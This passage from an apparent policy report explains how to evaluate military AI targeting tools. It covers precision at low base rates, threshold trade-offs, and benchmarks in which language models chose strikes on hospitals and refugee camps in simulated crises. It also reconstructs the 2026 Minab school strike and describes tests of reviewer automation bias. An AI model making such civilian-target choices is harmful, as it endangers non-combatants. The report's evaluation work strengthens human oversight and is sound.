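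Evaluators then have to separate results by terrain, weather, sensor and object type, because an average can hide a failure. Suppose a test set has 900 desert images, on which the model is right 90 percent of the time, and 100 snow images, on which it is right 20 percent of the time. The overall score is 83 percent, which would badly mislead a force about to fight in winter. Four terrains, three kinds of weather, three sensors and ten object types make 360 combinations, far more than most forces can fill with good test cases. Evaluators can start with the combinations the operation is most likely to encounter and mark the others as untested.

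*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. The paper recommends that developers tell users where a system performs badly as well as where it performs well. A summary of related work from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, adds that commanders should set the time, place and context in which their staff may use a system. Reporting results separately for each condition makes such limits possible. A commander could then allow a model on daylight desert imagery but forbid it in snow, a decision that an 83 percent average could not justify.

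### Precision when targets are rare

"Correct 60 percent of the time" could mean that Maven detected 60 percent of the objects present, or that 60 percent of its detections were correct. These two figures can differ widely, depending largely on the base rate, which is the share of screened persons or objects that are lawful targets.

A model's precision, the share of its nominations that are correct, depends on how common targets are among the objects it screens. For example, suppose a model detects 90 percent of targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of non-targets. On a test set of 500 targets and 500 non-targets, it makes 450 correct nominations and 25 false ones, so its precision is about 95 percent. With the same error rates, on a set of 500 targets and 9,500 non-targets, or 19 non-targets for every target, it makes 450 correct nominations and 475 false ones, so its precision is about 49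 percent.

In general, where *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of targets detected and *f* the share of non-targets wrongly flagged:

precision = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The table applies the formula to the same model and 10,000 objects.

| Base rate | Correct nominations | False nominations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
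| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Overall accuracy, the share of all objects that the model classifies correctly, hides the problem. At a base rate of 5 percent, the model correctly classifies 450 targets and 9,025 non-targets. Its accuracy is therefore just under 95 percent, slightly lower than the 95 percent that software would score by never nominating anything.

The base rate also changes during a campaign. Suppose the force destroys 400 of the 500 targets and no new ones appear. When the model screens the remaining 9,600 objects, it finds 90 of the 100 remaining targets and flags the same 475 non-targets. Precision drops from 49 to 16 percent because the strikes left fewer targets to find. A platform can reduce this effect by recording which objects reviewers have already ruled out as targets, provided that someone notices when the use of one of those objects changes.

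To use the formula, evaluators need an estimate of the base rate in the theatre. They can get one by drawing a random sample from everything the system screens, whether or not the system flagged it, and independently establishing the status of each object. This is slow, and it may be impossible to do well when the objects are people. If evaluators can only narrow the base rate to between 1 and 5 percent, they should report precision as a range, here 15 to 49 percent. They should never give a commander a single precision figure from a balanced test set as a forecast.

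### Moving the threshold

Most models give each object a score, and objects that score above a threshold are nominated. The next table shows the trade-off between false nominations and missed targets for one model, using invented but plausible settings and, again, 500 targets among 10,000 objects.

| Threshold | Targets detected | Non-targets flagged | Correct | False | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
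| Loose | 97% | 15% | 485 | 1,425 | 15 | 25% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 450 | 475 | 50 | 49% |
| Strict | 70% | 1% | 350 | 95 | 150 | 79% |
| Very strict | 40% | 0.2% | 200 | 19 | 300 | 91% |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one removes 380 false nominations and loses 100 targets. The next step removes only 76 more false nominations and loses another 150 targets. Commanders and their lawyers have to decide where to stop, because either a false nomination or a missed launcher may kill a family, and the counts alone can't settle that choice. Evaluators should show them the whole table, not just the row the vendor prefers.

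A better model can partly reduce the trade-off. To reach 95 percent precision at this base rate while still detecting 90 percent of targets, the model would have to flag only about 0.25 percent of non-targets, a twentieth of the original rate. An improvement that large is worth asking for, but adjusting a setting won't produce it.

Evaluators should choose the threshold on one set of data and measure the result on another, because a threshold that fits one set by chance will look better on that set than it is. If units can change the threshold in the field, evaluators should measure the result at every permitted setting. A quota also sets the threshold when staff work down a ranked list until they have enough names. In the table, a headquarters that asks for 445 nominations gets 95 false ones, and one that asks for 1,910 gets 1,425.

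### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

Some systems assign a confidence to each output, such as 90 percent. To check whether these figures are accurate, evaluators group the outputs by confidence and count how many in each group were correct. If the model assigned 90 percent confidence to 200 detections, about 180 should be correct. If only 120 are, the model is overconfident, and anyone who takes the figure literally will trust it too much. This check also needs separate results for each setting, because a model whose confidence is accurate in the desert may still assign 90 percent to detections in snow when fewer of them are correct.

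The base rate also affects whether the model's stated confidence is accurate. If the model in the worked example assigns 95 percent confidence to every nomination, that figure is accurate on the balanced test set. But in the theatre, where 5 percent of objects are targets, fewer than half of its nominations are correct.

If only the mix of cases has changed, evaluators can correct the figure. The model flags 90 percent of targets and 5 percent of non-targets, so a flag multiplies the odds that an object is a target by 18. On the balanced set, those odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 18 to 1, a 95 percent probability. In the theatre, they start at 1 to 19 and end at 18 to 19, a 49 percent probability. The correction fails if the objects look different, as they did in the Philippines, because then the factor of 18 is wrong too.

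Evaluators need to check calibration as well as the detection and false-flag rates, because a model can be well calibrated without being useful. In this example, software that gave every object a 5 percent chance of being a target would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish a launcher from a bus.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models are harder to score, because many of the questions officers ask them have no agreed answer. One approach is to let the models make decisions in a simulation and count the clearly unlawful choices. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used this approach in 90 simulated air crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each run, a single model played six anonymous nations for 14 turns, and every nation chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each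 on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power facilities, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

Drinkall's Civilian Target Rate is, despite its name, a count of the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation. It was 3.47 for LLaMA-3.1, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The study also reports breach rates, the share of simulations with at least one such strike. These were 66.7 percent for LLaMA-3.1, about a third for GPT-4o and 16.7 percent for Gemini-2.5. Breach rates did not differ significantly between crises set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

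The casualty metric adapts the non-combatant casualty value from former US doctrine. Each dual-use or civilian target has a fixed number of expected casualties, averaged from three historical attacks. The number is 5 for a bridge, 86 for a refugee camp and 221 for a residential city. The mean across all strikes on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, and it rose for all three models because they chose more harmful kinds of target as the crises went on.

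Six nations each taking three actions per turn for 14 turns make 252 choices per simulation, and a player choosing at random would hit civilian targets about 42 times. The models did so between one and four times on average, which is far better than chance but still unacceptable for a rule with no exceptions. Breach rates also grow with the length of the game, since every turn is another opportunity. The casualty metric doesn't track total expected casualties. A model that hits one refugee camp, with 86 expected casualties, scores 86, while a model that hits 20 bridges, with 100 expected casualties, scores 5.

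Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, that the fixed casualty values ignore factors such as warnings and time of day, and that there is no human baseline. No human operators took part, so the study can't show what an officer would have approved. Newer models have superseded the three it tested. The study's main lasting contributions are its method, which evaluators can repeat on any model, and its finding that behaviour can get worse over a long exchange, which a test of single questions would miss.

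### Newer tests of language models on the law of war

The simplest alternative is to ask a model for something plainly illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. The models refused most of them. But these prompts asked for overt violations, and a targeting officer is much more likely to ask for a ranked list of targets that happens to include a clinic.

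*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of the rules with 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military documents. Scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 percent. GPT-4o was among the top scorers at 95.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 scored 94.1 percent, yet both attacked civilian targets in some of Drinkall's simulations. One sample question suggests how this is possible. It describes an attack likely to cause 15 civilian casualties and asks for the main constraint. The correct option is that the expected harm must not be excessive, so a model can answer correctly by recognising the rule, without judging whether 15 casualties would be excessive. Johns and colleagues caution that a high score is evidence of competence on structured questions, not of readiness for autonomous use.

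*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) set a harder test, asking nine models for a plan of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6's plans complied with the law in 92.0 percent of the situations where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro's in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in 85.0 percent. The smallest models, which can run on a laptop, complied in 31.0 to 38.5 percent. When a plan broke a rule, the model had usually failed to identify that the rule applied. Asking for explicit reasoning before the plan raised compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points in the five models that supported it.

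Terrain mattered here too, although the models saw only text. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 for tactical quality in open country and 0.80 in cities. Removing 40 percent of the sentences in a scenario lowered its overall score from 0.84 to 0.74, and removing 60 percent lowered it to 0.52. Replacing 40 percent of the tactical data with contradictory reports lowered it to 0.48, because models tended to pick one report and ignore the conflict. The scores cover factors such as timing and the safety of friendly forces, but they don't measure the effect on civilians.

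Li and colleagues also compressed the small models to make them run faster, and legal compliance fell sharply. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate dropped from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. A force that deploys a compressed model therefore can't rely on test results for the full version.

The differences at the top of the WARBENCH ranking are less reliable than the gap between large and small models. Three of the ranked language models also did the scoring, using checklists written by military lawyers. In a check on 27 scenarios, individual models using the checklists agreed with human experts 85 to 93 percent of the time, so a gap of 3.5 points between two ranked models could come from the scoring. The scoring models also had no ground truth for violations involving disproportionate force, which made up 38 percent of all violations.

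Evaluators can test a model's consistency without knowing the correct answer. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives a model the same incident twice with the parties swapped. A verdict that changed with the attacker's nationality would be a defect on any reading of the law. In one example, a 2,000-pound bomb dropped to kill a single suspected militant also kills 106 civilians. The model called the strike a severe violation and a likely war crime whether the attacker was Saudi Arabia or Yemen, but when it was Yemen, the model first questioned the premise of the scenario.

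None of these tests includes the prompts, documents and tools that a language model uses in a working platform. CSIS lists Maven tools that let users question documents they have uploaded, work with assistants with access to the organisation's information, and build new functions on top of the model. Each assistant is configured differently and may answer the same question differently. Probasco and Burtell's team expect operators to use such flexible systems for tasks that nobody has validated. A force can keep testing manageable by publishing a list of tasks that evaluators have tested, such as summarising a file or sorting radar stations by type, and having the platform flag any request outside it.

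## Tracing errors through the whole targeting process

A language model that summarises a target file accurately will reproduce any mistake in the file. Testing the model alone can't reveal such mistakes, so evaluators have to find out where the file came from. They can map the targeting workflow before they test any part of it.

The map has a row for every step at which a person or a program creates, changes or approves a nomination. In each row, evaluators record the input, its age and source, who or what acts on it, what the next person sees, and how someone could notice an error. Evaluators should measure age from the day someone last observed the site, because the last edit to the record may have been made years later.

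Evaluators can make a better map by tracing a few dozen already processed nominations backwards, from the commander's approval to the photograph or report that started each one. Written procedure is a poor basis for the map because staff skip steps when they are busy. Staff at each desk show evaluators what was on the screen. If nobody can say how old a piece of data was, evaluators record its age as "unknown" and the force treats this as a problem to fix.

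### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards navy base. The US government has published no findings on the strike, so accounts of the cause rest on unnamed officials, journalists' analysis of satellite images, and inference from how US targeting normally works.

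Accounts of what the target record contained come from unnamed officials. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies much of the military's target intelligence, had sent Central Command data on the building with a code marking it as a military target, and officers there used that data to set the coordinates. The exact entry is still unclear. One source for the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) said the record listed the building as a factory. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building or the intelligence had been wrong. Later reporting mostly supports the explanation that the intelligence was wrong because the record was outdated.

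The satellite images are firmer evidence, because anyone can check them. The Times found that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post dates the wall to 2015 and says the separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. It also found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from 2017. In 2022 more walls separated a medical clinic from the rest of the compound. So by the day of the strike, the school had looked different from the base for about ten years. It also had a website and social media accounts, according to a Reuters investigation that the Air Force Times cites.

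A letter from 25 senators, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published in July, summarises press reports that a US intelligence analyst remarked as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the authoritative target database. Others reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. An unnamed US official gave a similar account in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), adding that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school.

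Reported death tolls differ. Iranian officials told the Times in March that at least 175 people had died. Iranian state media later gave a toll that CNN reported as 168 children and 14 adults, and the Associated Press as 168 in total. The best-documented count comes from Airwars, a London conflict-monitoring group, which has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and estimates the total at between 157 and 168.

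The Minab investigation has been slow to produce public findings. In 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul and explain what had happened. An investigating officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a report on Minab in April. On 19 May, the head of Central Command said the work was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. They were still unreleased on 26 November, when Newsweek published O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). President Trump has said both that he didn't think the United States carried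 out the strike and that old intelligence might have been the cause.

### The checks between the record and the strike

The table maps the workflow for Minab as far as press reports allow. An evaluator with access to the logs could fill in the unknowns.

| Step | Input, its age and source | Who or what acts | What the next person sees | How someone could notice the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the record | Defense Intelligence Agency data that still had the building as a military site | Analysts at the agency or at Central Command | A numbered site with a military code | Comparing old and new images; reading the 2019 remark |
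| Developing the target | The same record | Central Command officers, possibly with Maven | Coordinates and perhaps a priority; unknown whether the record's age | Age warnings in the software; new images |
| Checking protected sites | A no-strike list, which staff knew to be out of date | Unknown | Presumably no match | Comparing the list with public maps |
| Review before the strike | The target file and satellite images | Human reviewers, if the review took place | Unknown | Image-comparison software, on request |
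| Legal advice and approval | The target file | Legal advisers and a senior commander | An approved target | Asking when anyone last observed the site |
| Damage assessment | Images from after the strike | Intelligence analysts | A damage report | A full review of all earlier intelligence |

Responsibility was already unclear at the first step. Every site in the target database has an agency that must keep its entry current. One person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that updating this site's entry was "probably" the job of either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff. The Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency until the war made it a main target.

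Several checks should have followed. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers should compare it with newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. An optional procedure called target vetting also tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, says it is unclear whether anyone started vetting for Minab. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign, but three people familiar with vetting told the Washington Post that the operation's speed and scale may have left older targets without an updated check.

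The most serious allegation is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes this to sources, two of whom gave the reason as "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the platform that staff use to develop targets. This is consistent with the claim that target developers didn't know about the school, because an alert about a record's age indicates that the record may be wrong but not what has changed on the ground.

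The Pentagon also keeps a no-strike list of protected places such as schools, hospitals and mosques. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian-protection office in 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office.

Damage assessment can't help the people who were in the building, but it can correct the record before the next strike. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two stages of the assessment within a week, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third, a review of all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. CNN's sources said both could have run at the same time, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders who were still launching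 strikes.

### Was AI at fault?

The case against blaming AI is fairly strong. Investigators looked at whether AI models had caused the error, and officials told the Times that this was unlikely. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) drew on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound would have been a deliberate target, one planners chose in advance, probably from a list the US had built over decades. In their account, people missed the changes in the images and public information about the school, or failed to enter it in the database.

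Much of this describes normal practice, though, rather than what anyone saw happen in this case. Albergotti's sources said human reviewers would have looked at the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike, which is a reason to expect a review but doesn't establish that one took place.

The evidence that AI was involved is just as indirect. Maven helped pick and rank the campaign's targets, but the Washington Post did not report that it suggested the school. A former senior defence official told the paper he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a target list. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. O'Connor mentions reports that blamed over-reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, but does not say what the AI did.

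An outdated record and AI could both have contributed. People may have left the error in the database, and Maven may then have moved the record up a list faster than anyone could check it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which simply copies current military tasks can speed up that kind of error. The outdated record is the cause best supported by public evidence, but what Maven did with it is unknown.

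A perfect model score would not have prevented such an error. A faultless ranking model would still have placed a building with a naval code among the naval targets. A perfect image model might have recognised a playground, but only if someone had run it on a recent enough picture. If evaluators had taken their answer key from the target database, the ranking model would have scored 100 percent, because the key would also have listed the school as a military site. More generally, if 2 percent of the records behind 1,000 nominations are out of date in a way that changes the target's status, a flawless model will still produce 20 false nominations.

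Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can take in far more information than people can. This is plausible for software that searches the web or compares new images with old ones, but it doesn't hold for software that reads the target database and ranks its entries. Image comparison was apparently available at the time, but reviewers commonly used it only on targets where they had already noticed something odd.

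### Why a second check may add little

Adding another check after an error like this helps less if the new check misses the same errors as the old one.

Take 100 nominations that rest on wrong records, and two checks that each miss 20 of them. If the misses are independent, the second check also misses 20 percent of the 20 that got past the first, and 4 reach the commander. But both checks may rely on the same outdated record, and the 20 may be the cases in which nothing in that record looks odd. Then the second check misses exactly the same 20. In general:

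share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

With the figures above, the two checks together miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of errors if their misses are independent, and at worst 0.2 × 1 = 20 percent, if the second check misses every error the first one misses. The combined rate can also fall below 4 percent, even to zero, if the second check is good at catching the errors the first one misses. So an evaluator who knows only that each check misses 20 percent of errors can't tell where between zero and 20 percent the combined rate falls.

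Most real pairs of checks will fall in between. The last column of the next table shows a case where 15 of the 100 errors are invisible to anyone who works from the shared record. Every check misses those 15, and each also misses 5 of the other 85, independently of the other checks.

| Number of checks | Errors left if all misses are independent | Errors left if 15 are invisible in the shared record |
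|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 15.0 |

The third and fourth checks take staff time and remove almost no errors. A check that doesn't use the record, such as a new satellite picture, would reduce the 15 errors to 3 even if it missed 20 percent of them.

Several of the checks at Minab appear to have shared this weakness. A legal adviser who reads a file that describes a building as naval can correctly conclude that naval buildings are lawful targets. The commander then reads the same file with the lawyer's approval attached. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence breached the duty to take feasible precautions, and it lists reliance on multiple intelligence sources among earlier US safeguards. That safeguard helps only if the sources are separate observations. Three reports that copied their description of the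 building from one database entry count as one source.

A check that runs only on request has a similar flaw. If software compares old and new images only after a reviewer flags an anomaly, it can confirm or dismiss the reviewer's suspicion, but it can't catch anything the reviewer missed. Running the comparison on every fixed target would make it a separate check.

Checks can also fail together because people rely on one another. The New York Times reported that before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, although the agency had worked from outdated maps. Each additional signature on a file can strengthen this kind of assumption, so a check's miss rate may rise when staff know that other checks will follow.

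To measure how often both checks miss the same errors, evaluators have to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the test and put them all through each check separately. Normal operation doesn't provide this data, because the second check never receives the cases that the first one stopped. If each check misses 20 of 100 seeded errors and both miss the same 15, the force has less protection than it thought, and evaluators should be able to learn why from those 15 files.

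### Testing the data and the interface

Evaluators can begin by checking the real database, which doesn't require an exercise. They draw a random sample of records, compare each one with recent images and local sources, and count those that no longer match. If 10 of 200 records have errors that change a site's status, about 5 percent of all records probably do. The sample should come from the sites that the war plan would attack, since the database as a whole may be more accurate. At Minab, a low-priority category had suddenly become a main target. Evaluators also ask the agency responsible for each sampled record whether it knows that the record is its job.

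*Outdated records.* The seeded version of this test uses real places that have changed, such as a barracks that is now a clinic. Evaluators enter the old record into the workflow and leave the newer images where staff would normally find them. They vary the age of the record and how visible the change is, from a new sign to a new wall and a sports field, and log the step at which someone stops the nomination. Half the old records should describe sites that haven't changed. Otherwise a team could score perfectly by rejecting every old record, which would be unworkable in a war. The test should run on a separate copy of the database so that no false entry can reach a real target list.

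*Conflicting sources.* Evaluators enter the remark "this building now appears to be a school" in each tool that analysts use, one at a time, and check whether it reaches the person developing the target. This test could have found the fault behind the 2019 remark with little effort. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases were never connected to the authoritative one, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. If the remark gets through from seven tools out of ten, the other three need a connection or someone assigned to copy corrections across. Where the remark does arrive, evaluators check whether the software shows staff both descriptions or only one.

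*Missing protected sites.* Evaluators first test the no-strike list itself. They compile schools, clinics and places of worship from sources that weren't used to make the list, and count how many are on it. If 240 of 300 are there, the list misses about a fifth of such places. They then remove some known entries from a test copy and nominate those buildings as targets. If any are approved, the list was their only protection. Some targeting experts favour an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps, which evaluators can test in the same way. Public maps have gaps and an enemy can falsify them, so a match should prompt a closer look, but the lack of a match should never count as proof that a building is military.

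Evaluators record whether each screen in the workflow shows when someone last observed the site, who observed it, and whether apparently separate sources rely on the same observation. A single "last reviewed" date can mislead people. If analysts looked at the Minab site several times without updating its entry, each review could have made an old description look more recent. Evaluators should also check whether the observation date appears on every later screen, because an analyst may see it but the summary that the commander approves may omit it, for example if a language model dropped it when condensing the file. Finding out whether people act on the date once they see it requires an experiment with reviewers.

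Evaluators should record how often each warning appears, how often the flagged record turns out to be wrong, who can override the warning, and whether the system logs who overrode it and why. If the software marks 900 of 1,000 files as out of date, users will learn to click past the mark, and it won't help them pick out the files that matter. Evaluators should also include test cases in which the warning is right and users have little time. A force could also have the software block approval until someone has looked at a recent image. That would make "expediency" harder to act on, but it would also delay some lawful strikes. A trial can measure that delay. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. Requiring a visible observation date in the test gives buyers a reason to ask for that feature.

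## Testing whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

A reviewer who sees that nobody has observed a building for ten years may reject the nomination or approve it anyway because the software ranked it highly. To find out which, evaluators plant errors among the nominations and count how many the reviewers approve.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that people can do this even when other information contradicts the machine. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for instance by approving a fuel truck as a target because the software labelled it a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. For example, a reviewer who relies on Maven's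 blue no-strike boxes may not look for a school where there is no box.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* gives a military example from the 2003 Iraq war, when US Patriot air-defence systems fired on friendly aircraft. Two such accidents killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them to technical faults and an established habit of leaving the system on its automated settings.

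Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice when it should have been followed, and it can also kill people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

A test therefore needs correct nominations as well as false ones, so that it can detect both faults.

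### Seeded errors and a group without the AI

People also make mistakes without software, so a count of missed errors doesn't by itself show automation bias. Evaluators need a comparison group. They divide reviewers at random and give everyone the same files, evidence and time, but only one group sees the system's recommendations and warnings. The table shows invented but plausible results.

| Test case | Error counted | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
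|---|---|---|---|
| The system nominates something that is not a lawful target | Reviewer approves it | 15% | 35% |
| The system gives no warning about a protected site | Reviewer overlooks the site | 12% | 30% |
| The system nominates a lawful target | Reviewer rejects it | 25% | 10% |

The first row shows errors of commission. Reviewers would have approved 15 percent of the false nominations without the machine's recommendation, which added 20 points. The second row shows errors of omission, to which the recommendation added 18 points. In the third row, the recommendation helped. Algorithm aversion may still explain some of the remaining 10 percent, which evaluators can check by asking those reviewers why they said no.

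Overall accuracy can rise even when reviewers approve more false nominations. Suppose these reviewers handle 2,000 nominations, of which 100 are false. Without advice, they approve 15 false nominations and reject 475 correct ones. With advice, they approve 35 false nominations and reject 190 correct ones. Their accuracy rises from about 76 percent to about 89 percent, but the number of false nominations they approve more than doubles.

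An experiment by the Polish psychologist Michal Klichowski shows the value of a comparison group. Participants had to pick the most likely terrorist from six fictional people. HealthExec's *Experiments suggest AI implementation without AI education 'leads to increasing human stupidity'* reports that 85 percent of 1,500 participants chose one of the least likely suspects after watching an AI robot do so. People who had not seen the robot's choice chose more reasonably, so the puzzle itself did not cause the errors.

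A third group can receive the same recommendations attributed to a human analyst. If its reviewers approve just as many false nominations, they are deferring to advice in general, and a remedy aimed at trust in machines will not address the cause.

The seeded errors should resemble the system's own. The best source is the false nominations the model produced when evaluators tested it alone. Reviewers will easily catch obvious errors, such as a swimming pool labelled as a launcher, and their score will then overstate how well they catch the system's real mistakes.

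Many researchers use a design in which each participant answers, sees the machine's advice and may then change the answer. This needs fewer people and shows exactly who changed their mind. But it differs from using Maven, where nobody has to commit to an answer before the yellow box appears. Having committed to one may make people more willing to defend it.

### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

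Kahn and colleagues used this answer-first design with future US Army officers at the West Point military academy. Of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory course in May 2025, 236 took part for a small bonus on their marks. Kahn's team compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had some university education.

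Participants used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of either 10 or 7 seconds. In most of the ten rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

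Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent, but the same paper also gives 8.3 and 18.2 percent for what seems to be the same behaviour. The figures differ mainly because the first pair is a share of all easier trials with AI advice (20 of 516 for cadets and 143 of 1,592 for civilians), including the roughly half in which the advice was right and couldn't cause this error. If exactly half the advice was wrong, the rates would be 7.8 percent for cadets (20 of 258) and 18.0 percent for civilians (143 of 796). The second pair covers only trials with wrong advice and also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Its 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians.

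The second pair is the useful one for targeting because it estimates what happens once a reviewer sees a false nomination. The first pair would fall if the advice became more accurate, even if people were just as likely to accept wrong advice.

Both groups were also recorded as rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of trials (44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 for civilians). This figure is doubtful evidence for algorithm aversion, which Kahn and colleagues report as more common than automation bias, because they define following advice as switching to it. A cadet who answered "enemy", received the correct advice "enemy" and kept the answer therefore seems to count as having rejected it. The cadets had got 77 percent of their practice rounds right. If they did as well in the experiment, they already had the right answer in about 199 of the 258 trials with correct advice, and only about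 30 of the 229 recorded rejections were real. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

Cadets switched answers less than civilians whatever the advice, so their low rate of automation bias could come from a general reluctance to change their answers. But a rough calculation on the same assumptions suggests that they accepted correct advice about half the time when it contradicted them, and wrong advice about one time in ten. That would mean they could tell good advice from bad. Any force that repeats the test should count switches from right and wrong first answers separately, which would settle the question.

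Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the survey said the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret the effect of testing as good calibration, since a tested system deserves more trust. But the advice was random however the survey described the testing, so the cadets were responding to a false claim. If officers behave the same way at work, an evaluator's favourable report will make reviewers less likely to question the system, even in conditions the evaluator never tested.

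The comparison has other limits. The participants were students, no lives were at stake, and the median cadet finished in 12 minutes. The two surveys took place three years apart, and AI chatbots became common in between. The cadets were much better at the task than the civilians, who got 52 percent of their practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The experiment could not detect omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

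The civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's larger study of about 9,000 adults. Across the full sample, people changed their answers after 23 percent of all recommendations. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's higher rate to overconfidence, arguing that people who know a little about AI don't yet know where it fails. These rates cover responses to both right and wrong advice, so they measure how much advice influences people, not how often it misleads them.

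### Deferring to a random robot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result. Participants played drone operators in 12 trials. In each trial they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike.

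The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant in half the trials. The 135 students in the first experiment reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of these disagreements, and the 423 American adults in the second, online experiment did so in 67.3 percent. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 percent on their first answers to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed, and the online adults' accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent.

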